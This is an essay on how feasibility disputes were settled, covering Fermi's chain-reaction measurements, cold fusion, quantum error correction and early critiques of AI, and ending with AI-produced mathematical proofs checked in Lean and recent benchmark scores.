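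It was still uncertain whether those neutrons could sustain a reaction, because uranium, graphite and impurities all absorb some of them. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of 1945, reduces the question to the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if 100 neutrons lead to 99 new ones and grows if they lead to 105.

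The physicists could measure *k* without building a reactor. At Columbia University in 1941, Enrico Fermi's group stacked graphite into a cube about eight feet across, with seven tons of uranium oxide spaced evenly through it. They put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell off with height. Fission replaces some of the lost neutrons, so a slower decline meant a higher *k*. From the rate of decline they calculated what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile of the same design, from which no neutrons could leak. Later test piles gave the following values, according to Smyth:

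| Date | Uranium in the pile | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2–5% impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide, under 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |

In the autumn of 1941 everyone agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise *k*, but nobody was certain it would pass 1. The disagreement was manageable because optimists and pessimists could both see what to try next. They bought purer uranium and graphite, measured again, and got a *k* of 1.007. This is only just enough, since the number of neutrons takes about 100 generations to double and a real pile also loses some through its sides. Smyth records that further tests gave 1.07 for the uranium-metal section of the planned reactor and 1.04 for one of the oxide sections.

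The reactor first ran on 2 December 1942, initially at half a watt. A review committee whose members had engineering backgrounds happened to be assessing the Chicago project at the time. The US government paid for nearly all of the work. Two early Chicago contracts to study beryllium as an alternative to graphite came to $9,500 and $30,000, and the reactor's materials were worth about $1 million, according to the Nuclear Museum. The final proof came nine years after Rutherford's warning and less than four years after physicists learned of fission, but the public did not hear of it until 1945.

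The number *k* can be called an agreed intermediate measurement, meaning a number that both sides accept, that they can measure before the full system exists, and that a well-tested theory connects to the final result. Drexler compared his studies with the early chain-reaction calculations, but the physicists who made those calculations could soon check them against a measured *k*.

*k* doesn't fully explain the speed. The government expanded the project at the end of 1941, when the best measured value was still 0.87, and fear of a German bomb was a major reason for the funding. *k* also didn't show that anyone could make a weapon. That depended on separating uranium isotopes or producing plutonium, which raised feasibility questions of their own.

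### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, so deuterium nuclei must be fusing inside the metal.

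Fleischmann and Pons made a claim at level 2, that somebody had already done it. The doubters' best argument was that fusion on the scale they claimed would have killed them with radiation. About half of all fusions between two deuterium nuclei produce a neutron, and the average fusion releases about 3.65 million electronvolts. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone working beside such a cell would have received a deadly dose of radiation within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, some 20 million times too few for one watt.

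They answered that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process that released few neutrons. That is not impossible, but by proposing it they gave up the one prediction that other people could easily check. The neutrons they did report were also doubtful, because Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed within weeks that the gamma-ray signal offered as evidence for those neutrons had the wrong shape.

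Replication was cheap enough for many laboratories to try at once. Some announced success, but a group at Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat. The California Institute of Technology and Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann advised, made careful attempts and found neither excess heat nor fusion products. In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. It recommended against a special programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments.

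Most physicists had made up their minds by that summer, but the claim's supporters kept finding money for much longer. Utah had set aside $5 million, and its cold fusion institute stayed open until 1991. Toyota then paid for Fleischmann and Pons to work in France until 1998. The supporters' best argument was that success depended on packing enough deuterium into the palladium, which many of the failed replications might not have done. They also had some reports of excess heat that nobody had fully explained. In 2004, the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to look again. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling, but most did not think anyone had shown a nuclear cause.

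Google later paid for the kind of test that supporters had asked for. Its team of about 30 researchers spent several years trying to load palladium with as much hydrogen as possible and to measure heat more accurately. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they found no sign of cold fusion. The highest loadings were very hard to reach, so they could not rule out an effect at those levels.

In August 2025 a group led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on the Google project, reported a real but much smaller effect. The group fired deuterium ions at a palladium target and found, by counting neutrons, that using electricity to load the target with extra deuterium increased the number of fusions by about 15%. The apparatus used billions of times more energy than the fusion released, so the result does not support the 1989 claim. It does show that well-run experiments in a discredited area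 can still produce something worth knowing.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that one could factor large numbers quickly enough to break widely used encryption. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build one. Rolf Landauer of IBM suggested that papers on the subject carry a warning that the scheme would probably not work. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called the large quantum computer an experimenter's nightmare. Haroche later won a Nobel Prize for controlling single quantum systems.

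The skeptics' best argument against quantum computing was about noise. Many useful calculations require an error rate below one in ten billion operations, and even in 2024 the best large devices made about one error in a thousand. An ordinary computer can protect data by keeping copies and comparing them, but an unknown qubit can't be copied, and reading a qubit destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds.

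Shor and others found a way round this in 1995 and 1996. They spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, then measured only whether neighbouring qubits agreed, which reveals errors without revealing the data. Theorists went on to prove that if physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold, adding more qubits can make logical errors as rare as anyone likes. Above the threshold, the extra qubits do more harm than good. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls the threshold a minimum benchmark that experiments must reach. The approximate rule for the surface code, the most widely studied design, is:

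ε ∝ (*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2)

Here ε is the logical error rate, *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜₕ is the threshold. The code distance, *d*, measures the size of the code, which uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. Each time *d* rises by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of *p*ₜₕ/*p*, called Λ (lambda).

The threshold depends on what kind of noise one assumes. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), a review, puts it at about 1% for the surface code, while the introductory guide gives an upper limit of 10.9% under simpler assumptions. Experimenters could avoid that argument by measuring Λ directly, which only required building a larger code and checking whether it made fewer errors than a smaller one.

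In 2023 Google researchers found that a distance-5 code did slightly better than a distance-3 code, with a Λ of about 1.04. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reported a Λ of 2.14. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and made an error in 0.143% of its cycles, each lasting about a millionth of a second. It preserved information 2.4 times as long as its best single qubit.

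These figures show how large a code would have to be to reach an error rate of one in a million. The rate at distance 7 must fall by a factor of 1,430, and each increase of two in distance lowers it by a factor of 2.14. Nine increases lower it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,010, so ten are needed. That takes the distance to 27, which needs 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Google Quantum AI and Collaborators give the same figures. Such a logical qubit would still fail about once every second or two. Reaching one error in ten billion would take 22 increases, a distance of 51 and 5,201 physical qubits, if the trend held that far.

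The improvement might not hold at much lower error rates, which Google's researchers tested with a simpler code that corrects only one type of error at a time. The improvement stopped at about one error in ten billion cycles, because roughly once an hour a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits together. The researchers did not know what caused these bursts. On an earlier chip, bursts every ten seconds or so had stopped the improvement at about one error in a million cycles. The researchers attribute the later gain to a redesign of the chip's components.

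Those bursts matter because the mathematician Gil Kalai, the best-known remaining sceptic, has long argued that noisy devices could never support good error-correcting codes, partly because errors affect many qubits together. The Λ of 2.14 is strong evidence against that claim, although the bursts show that he was right to worry about shared errors. In December 2024 Kalai urged caution about Google's claims in general and suggested that they might reflect flaws in method. He and two colleagues had spent years re-examining the data from an earlier Google experiment.

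A result from different hardware makes such a flaw a less likely explanation. Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues at Harvard built surface codes from single atoms held by laser light. They too found that larger codes made fewer errors, and their improvement factor was also about 2.14. *Nature* published the work online in November 2025 and in print in January 2026.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a different objection in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 and in a later book. Describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying numbers, and he thought nobody would ever control so many. But describing the odds for 1,000 tossed coins takes as many numbers, and nobody has to control each of them to toss the coins. An operator controls the qubits one or two at a time, and error correction deals with small inaccuracies. Experiments since then support this reply for error-correcting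 codes of modest size.

These results concern memory, and a useful computer must also calculate with its logical qubits. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take just under a million physical qubits, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million. Google's 2024 chip had 105. Companies and governments have spent billions of dollars on the field, and a clear demonstration below the threshold came 29 years after the first codes. Sceptics can still reasonably question the cost and the timetable, but the claim that error correction cannot work in practice is now very hard to defend.

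### What molecular manufacturing lacked

For most of its history, molecular manufacturing had no equivalent of *k* or Λ. Smalley and Drexler disagreed about whether reactions would work reliably, but never agreed on a quantity to measure. A chemist who ran one reaction successfully in 1995 could not have said how much closer that brought a nanofactory. CBN Nano Technologies' published success rates are a start, but there is no accepted theory of how high the rates must be.

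A suitable number might be *r*, the average number of new faults that each attempt to repair a misplaced atom causes. If *r* is below 1, an operator who keeps repairing will eventually finish the structure, and if it is above 1, the damage tends to spread. Builders could measure *r* on a small structure long before anyone attempted a factory. It would not predict speed or cost, just as *k* did not predict the price of electricity.

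Some of the other disputes also had cheap early experiments. The Wrights spent less than $1,000, and dozens of laboratories could test cold fusion within weeks because they already owned most of the equipment. Testing Drexler's chemistry required an instrument that didn't exist and tool molecules that nobody had made. Quantum computing was expensive too, but each improvement in qubits gave researchers something to publish, and governments interested in code-breaking had a reason to keep funding it.

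An agreed measure doesn't guarantee a quick settlement. Flight could obviously be measured by distance and time in the air, yet a 24-mile flight changed few minds until the right people saw a flight themselves. Cold fusion had a precise expected neutron count, and when the neutrons were missing, its supporters changed the theory.

These four cases are also a biased sample, because people remember disputes that ended clearly and especially like stories in which a famous expert was wrong. The three successes out of four are therefore no evidence of how often ambitious proposals succeed. Newcomb saw this problem in 1901, when he wrote that past wonders were no reason to expect success with "a wonder long sought and never found". That reasoning was right, although he was wrong about flying machines. He also reminded readers that Congress had recently paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain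 with dynamite, an episode that hardly anyone remembers now.

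## 1965 to 2024: early disputes over what AI could do

AI researchers have had to defend the feasibility of their project since the 1950s, partly because some of their own predictions failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened in that time. His critics were often right about the limits of the programs of the day, but several also claimed that no such program could ever do certain things, and most of those claims have proved false.

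### Dreyfus and the chess program

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work that Simon and Allen Newell were leading there. The contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in every branch of the field. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. A chess program by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

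Dreyfus thought this was because programs lack people's ability to keep possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them all would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.

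He concluded that digital computers were suited to rote association and simple formal problems. They could manage chess and other complex formal problems only to a small extent, and could not manage everyday activities such as using language in context. Significant progress there would need a different kind of machine, and the brain was the only existing example. He wrote that current difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near".

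In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recalls with open pleasure arranging for Dreyfus to play a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. An AI newsletter printed the game next to Dreyfus's claim that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

His sentence was accurate for the programs he knew of in 1965. But he had also used it as evidence that AI was close to a limit, so it mattered that a program beat him two years later. The game showed that he had misjudged the state of computer chess, but it had no bearing on translation or horse racing.

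Papert's other criticisms have held up better than the joke. He wrote that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. He also wrote that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Later programs, also running on digital computers, could translate in context and recognise distorted images.

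Those later programs support part of what Dreyfus said, because they are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a written list of rules about goldenrod and jockeys. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He assumed that such a machine could not be digital, but a digital computer can simulate one.

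Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four areas in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation. He judged that neural networks now outperformed people at games, translation and pattern recognition but not at problem solving. Results in mathematics have since made that exception hard to defend. Dreyfus nonetheless has admirers again, according to Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, and some treat him as vindicated. Dreyfus deserves credit for doubting hand-written rules, but he was wrong about the limits of digital computers.

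### A theorem about one layer

In 1969, a year after accusing Dreyfus of generalising from one failed method, Papert published *Perceptrons* with Marvin Minsky, who later became Drexler's adviser. The book led many readers to generalise in the same way. It was about the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the 1950s amid great publicity. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

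A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. The standard example of its limits is "exclusive or", where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
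- With one input on, the answer must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- With both on, the answer must be no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be no greater than *t*.

The second condition makes *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. That contradicts the third condition, so there are no working weights for training to find.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and a third turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off.

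Minsky and Papert also proved limits on more powerful perceptrons, which have detectors that each examine part of an image before the weighted sum. Such a perceptron can tell whether an image contains an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector examines every position in the image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors that examine more and more positions as the image grows. These theorems are correct, but they cover only networks that learn in a single layer.

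*Perceptrons* offered no comparable theorem for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Minsky and Papert called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had ruled out neural networks altogether. People could have misread Scherzer's theorem about round electron lenses in the same way.

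The sociologist Olazaran traces the stronger reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a competing approach that was becoming established as the legitimate way to do AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the rivalry as between using computers to manipulate symbols and using them to simulate neurons. Papert complained in a later essay, *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history made him a character in a fairy tale.

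Neural networks faced other obstacles besides the book. Researchers had no widely known way to train several layers until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error. Computers were also too small. In a discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy* on the website LessWrong, one commenter argues that special hardware for large networks would have been unaffordable at the time. Nobody can say with much confidence how many years the mistaken verdict delayed the field.

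### Lighthill's 39 days

In Britain, demand for research grants raised the question of what AI could do. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers, so its chairman commissioned a report from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill charged for 39 days' work, at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey and four replies to it as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

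Lighthill singled out the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. If a program has *n* choices at each of *r* steps, there are *n*ʳ possible sequences. Papert had given 30 as a plausible number of legal moves per position in chess, and 7 in draughts. At those figures, looking six moves ahead means examining about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in chess.

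This arithmetic rules out searching every possibility. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristics" were ways to reduce it. Lighthill argued that heuristics worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, so the intelligence was human. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that nobody could yet know how much heuristics would achieve.

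Lighthill was right about the near future. He reported that most students of the subject thought general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and none appeared. Some of his correspondents had expected an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost. Deep Blue's victory came at the end of the 25 years that Lighthill had tried to foresee, and it still relied on chess knowledge that people had supplied. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to play better than any person by playing against itself.

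He was wrong about some tasks. He thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by 1998 a neural network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues developed was reading several million bank cheques a day.

The report severely affected AI research in Britain. In *Brain boxes*, the Royal Society's archivist, Bushell (2025), writes that funding for basic AI research there dried up quickly. Some work continued, but no major national effort followed until the 1980s.

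The review was a fair test, at least of whether AI research had kept its promises. An intelligent outsider can find that out in two months, and Lighthill was mostly right about it. He had no grants at stake and consulted about fifty people, and the council printed his opponents' objections. Two of the four replies largely supported him, including one from Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the AI department at Edinburgh.

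But Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill at the start, because it was worried about the cost of the American computers that the main AI groups wanted. Lighthill's classification was a more serious problem. He approved of automation with a practical purpose and of computer models of the nervous system, and he put everything else under "building robots", which he justified mainly by what it could contribute to the other two. Success in basic AI therefore tended to count as success in something else. Lighthill greatly admired Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but he decided that its main value lay in the study of human language. McCarthy complained that the scheme had no place for AI's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving independently of applications and brains.

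Lighthill also tentatively suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work.

Lighthill reviewed what others had written and ran no tests, like the National Research Council's committee on molecular manufacturing three decades later. But the committee did ask for experiments that could settle the matter. Lighthill recommended chess as a useful indicator but didn't name a level of play that would change his mind. McCarthy admitted that AI researchers made such judgements difficult. Too many of their papers, he wrote, had the "look ma, no hands" disease, reporting that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

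### What the brain proves

Feynman had offered the brain as an existence proof in 1959, and even Dreyfus accepted it up to a point. In a passage that Papert quotes, Dreyfus called it obvious that at least one information-processing device, the brain, produces intelligent behaviour. The human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, shows that human-level intelligence is possible under physical law (level 1 of the five-level scale). Any argument against machine intelligence that would also rule out brains must be wrong. Dreyfus's racing example comes close to this mistake. As Papert pointed out, people can't consider an infinity of facts either, and many lose bets because they miss a relevant one, such as a horse's allergy.

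Dreyfus disputed the claim that a digital computer can do the brain's job, and the brain's existence doesn't show that one can. The usual reply is that if the brain obeys known physics, a computer could in principle simulate it closely enough. That argument is good, but such a simulation might be hopelessly slow or expensive.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary enormously. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to perform the brain's tasks. A games console of that year could perform 10¹³, while 10¹⁷ would take about a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023. Both figures cover only running a suitable program, not finding one. The hundreds of millions of years that evolution took to produce the brain give no indication of how long engineers will need.

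Engineers also did not have to copy the brain's method to produce fluent language, just as aircraft designers did not have to copy flapping wings. By common estimates, a child hears at most about 100 million words before the age of 13. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, became fluent far less efficiently, after training on about 300 billion word fragments, a couple of thousand times as much text.

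### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

As language models grew larger, their errors in predicting text fell along smooth curves, but their scores on particular tasks often didn't. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In the GPT-3 family, for example, performance on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If abilities generally appeared this way, a dangerous one might also arrive without warning.

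Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰:

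| Each step right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 questions that each require ten correct steps, a model that gets 60% of steps right has a 55% chance of scoring zero, and the tester would probably conclude that it had no ability. An improvement from 90% to 99% per step looks like a leap because it raises the expected score from 35% to 90%.

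Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and most of the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a stricter scoring method.

Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in 2022 but doubted it explained everything, because some jumps occurred on tasks that didn't require a long answer. Later evidence partly supports them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported tasks on which performance, even under gentler scoring, stayed at chance until a model's text-prediction error fell below a certain level.

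The all-or-nothing score is also valid. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so for that person the ability does arrive quickly. The gradual score is more useful for forecasting. A developer who measures *p* in small models may be able to predict the jump, much as Fermi's group used *k* to predict a chain reaction before building a reactor. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4 in 2023, predicting its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The method works only if the developer knows which task to measure, and nobody can list every ability that might matter.

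### What language models would never do

LeCun, whose network had read the cheques, used almost the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models of the current type were doomed. These models generate one word fragment at a time, and each fragment has some chance of taking the answer off course. By his formula, if that chance is 1%, an answer 1,000 fragments long stays correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

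The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if a model can never recover from an error. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The model often identified its own mistakes and tried another approach, and its accuracy rose when it had more time to reason. The ten-step calculation has the same weakness, and so does any estimate of a nanofactory's failures that leaves out repair.

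LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He believed that no text explained this. By 2023, GPT-4 could easily answer questions of this kind. LeCun had wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what some text states outright.

Other claims of the period are harder to test. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. To illustrate this, they asked GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, what to do when a bear attacks and you have only some sticks, and it produced nonsense. Later models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller can answer that giving sensible advice is not the same as understanding, which may be true. But then no test of performance could count against their claim, and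 the claim would not help predict what the next model will be able to do.

From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued that language models couldn't plan. It published a set of problems to show this, which made its doubts much easier to check. Many of the problems involved stacking blocks, the same toy world that Winograd had used. GPT-4 solved about a third of the basic problems, but fewer than one in twenty when the researchers disguised them by giving the actions unrelated names. This suggested that the model was relying on familiar wording.

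The group ran the tests again on an early version of o1 in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the basic problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a harder set that needed 20 to 40 steps. The researchers reported all three figures and put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", which let their claim about ordinary language models stand. The technical distinction was reasonable, because OpenAI had trained o1 differently. But if read as a forecast about AI systems, the original claim was wrong within two and a half years, and AI agents that complete a day's programming work have since made the rest of it obsolete.

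## 2025 and 2026: which AI claims were settled, and by what evidence

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. This came true in May 2026, 59 years after his deadline, when a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and, as OpenAI reported, wrote a companion paper to explain it. In *About FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Within months hardly anyone disputed this, but in December people were still arguing about how much ordinary office work AI could do. The main reason for the difference is that mathematicians can now check an answer with very little effort.

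### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose takes a lot of work to check. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems whose answers they had kept private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* explains that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first thought its model had probably solved the second problem, and changed its mind only after other people had examined the attempt.

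A computer-checked proof avoids most of this work. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. Anyone can repeat the check, and the result is the same whether the author is a professor, an AI system or a company with a financial interest in the claim. OpenAI has promised in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* to take responsibility for the correctness of its results, but a reader who has the Lean files can check them without relying on that promise.

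On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. When Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case in 2025, specialists had to work through 127 pages to confirm it.

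People still have two things to check. The easier one is whether the author cheated, either by using Lean's "sorry" keyword to leave a gap in a proof or by adding new axioms. A search of the files reveals both. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the software company noze searched one release of ten AI-generated results and found neither in the main files. The files also came with instructions for rechecking the proofs on an independent kernel.

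It is harder to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The kernel can't check this because it has only the formal statement. If the translation is wrong, noze warns, the result is "a theorem that is true and off target". Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so subtracting 1 from 0 and then adding 1 gives 1. A statement that relies on the usual rule for subtraction can therefore have a meaning its author didn't intend.

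The original problem may also be unclear. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave number 124 on that list to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which solved it in Lean within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out an essential condition in two of them, and Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version.

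Checking a statement is still far less work than checking a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One of them, 199 pages long, proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer saw little room for anyone to rig it (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). They also reported that only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Such errors are normal in research mathematics, and Lean is meant to prevent them.

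### What the proofs settle

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, to AI systems or to people with heavy AI help. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis itself fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models.

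Counterexamples, which sometimes need more searching than insight, were a minority of the AI results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had produced over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 78 out of 372, or 21%. Some solutions also impressed experts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called those solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens had thought the weaker Riemann result was "complete science fiction".

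Research mathematics has therefore settled the first two levels of the five-level scale, which are that physical law permits a thing and that somebody has done it once. Reliability (level 3) is more complicated. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and 63% of those results were full solutions. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That rate would be unacceptable in bridge design, but it matters much less in mathematics because a checker can discard the failures, just as a nanofactory could discard flawed blocks if it could detect them.

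Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a full solution costs about $1,700 to $17,000, less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. Level 4 (useful scale and cost) therefore also looks settled for producing proofs.

The consequences, at level 5, are still open. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. Understanding those ideas may take a while. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who reported that a senior colleague had found one of the papers so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

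A Lean check also can't show who deserves credit for a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, proving that in some cases the equations give infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using, and the company denied this. Settling that dispute requires ordinary evidence about who knew what and when.

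### What rising scores establish

Most AI work has no equivalent of Lean. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and two of the hardest have changed a great deal:

| Benchmark | What counts as a success | First published best | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | The correct answer to an expert-level question | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% |
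| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a paid freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved both of the November scores.

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models of the time got it wrong, which partly explains the low starting score. The two scores also aren't strictly comparable, since Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models in the original paper could not. Neither point comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points. Some of the official answers were also wrong, which makes a high score harder to get. The exam settles a narrow claim at level 3, that a current system can answer about three in four very difficult questions with short, checkable answers.

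The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to a job. Its 240 projects came from freelancers who had already done them for clients on Upwork, and include animations for a set of earbuds and a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took 29 hours and earned about $600. Expert judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's at least as good.

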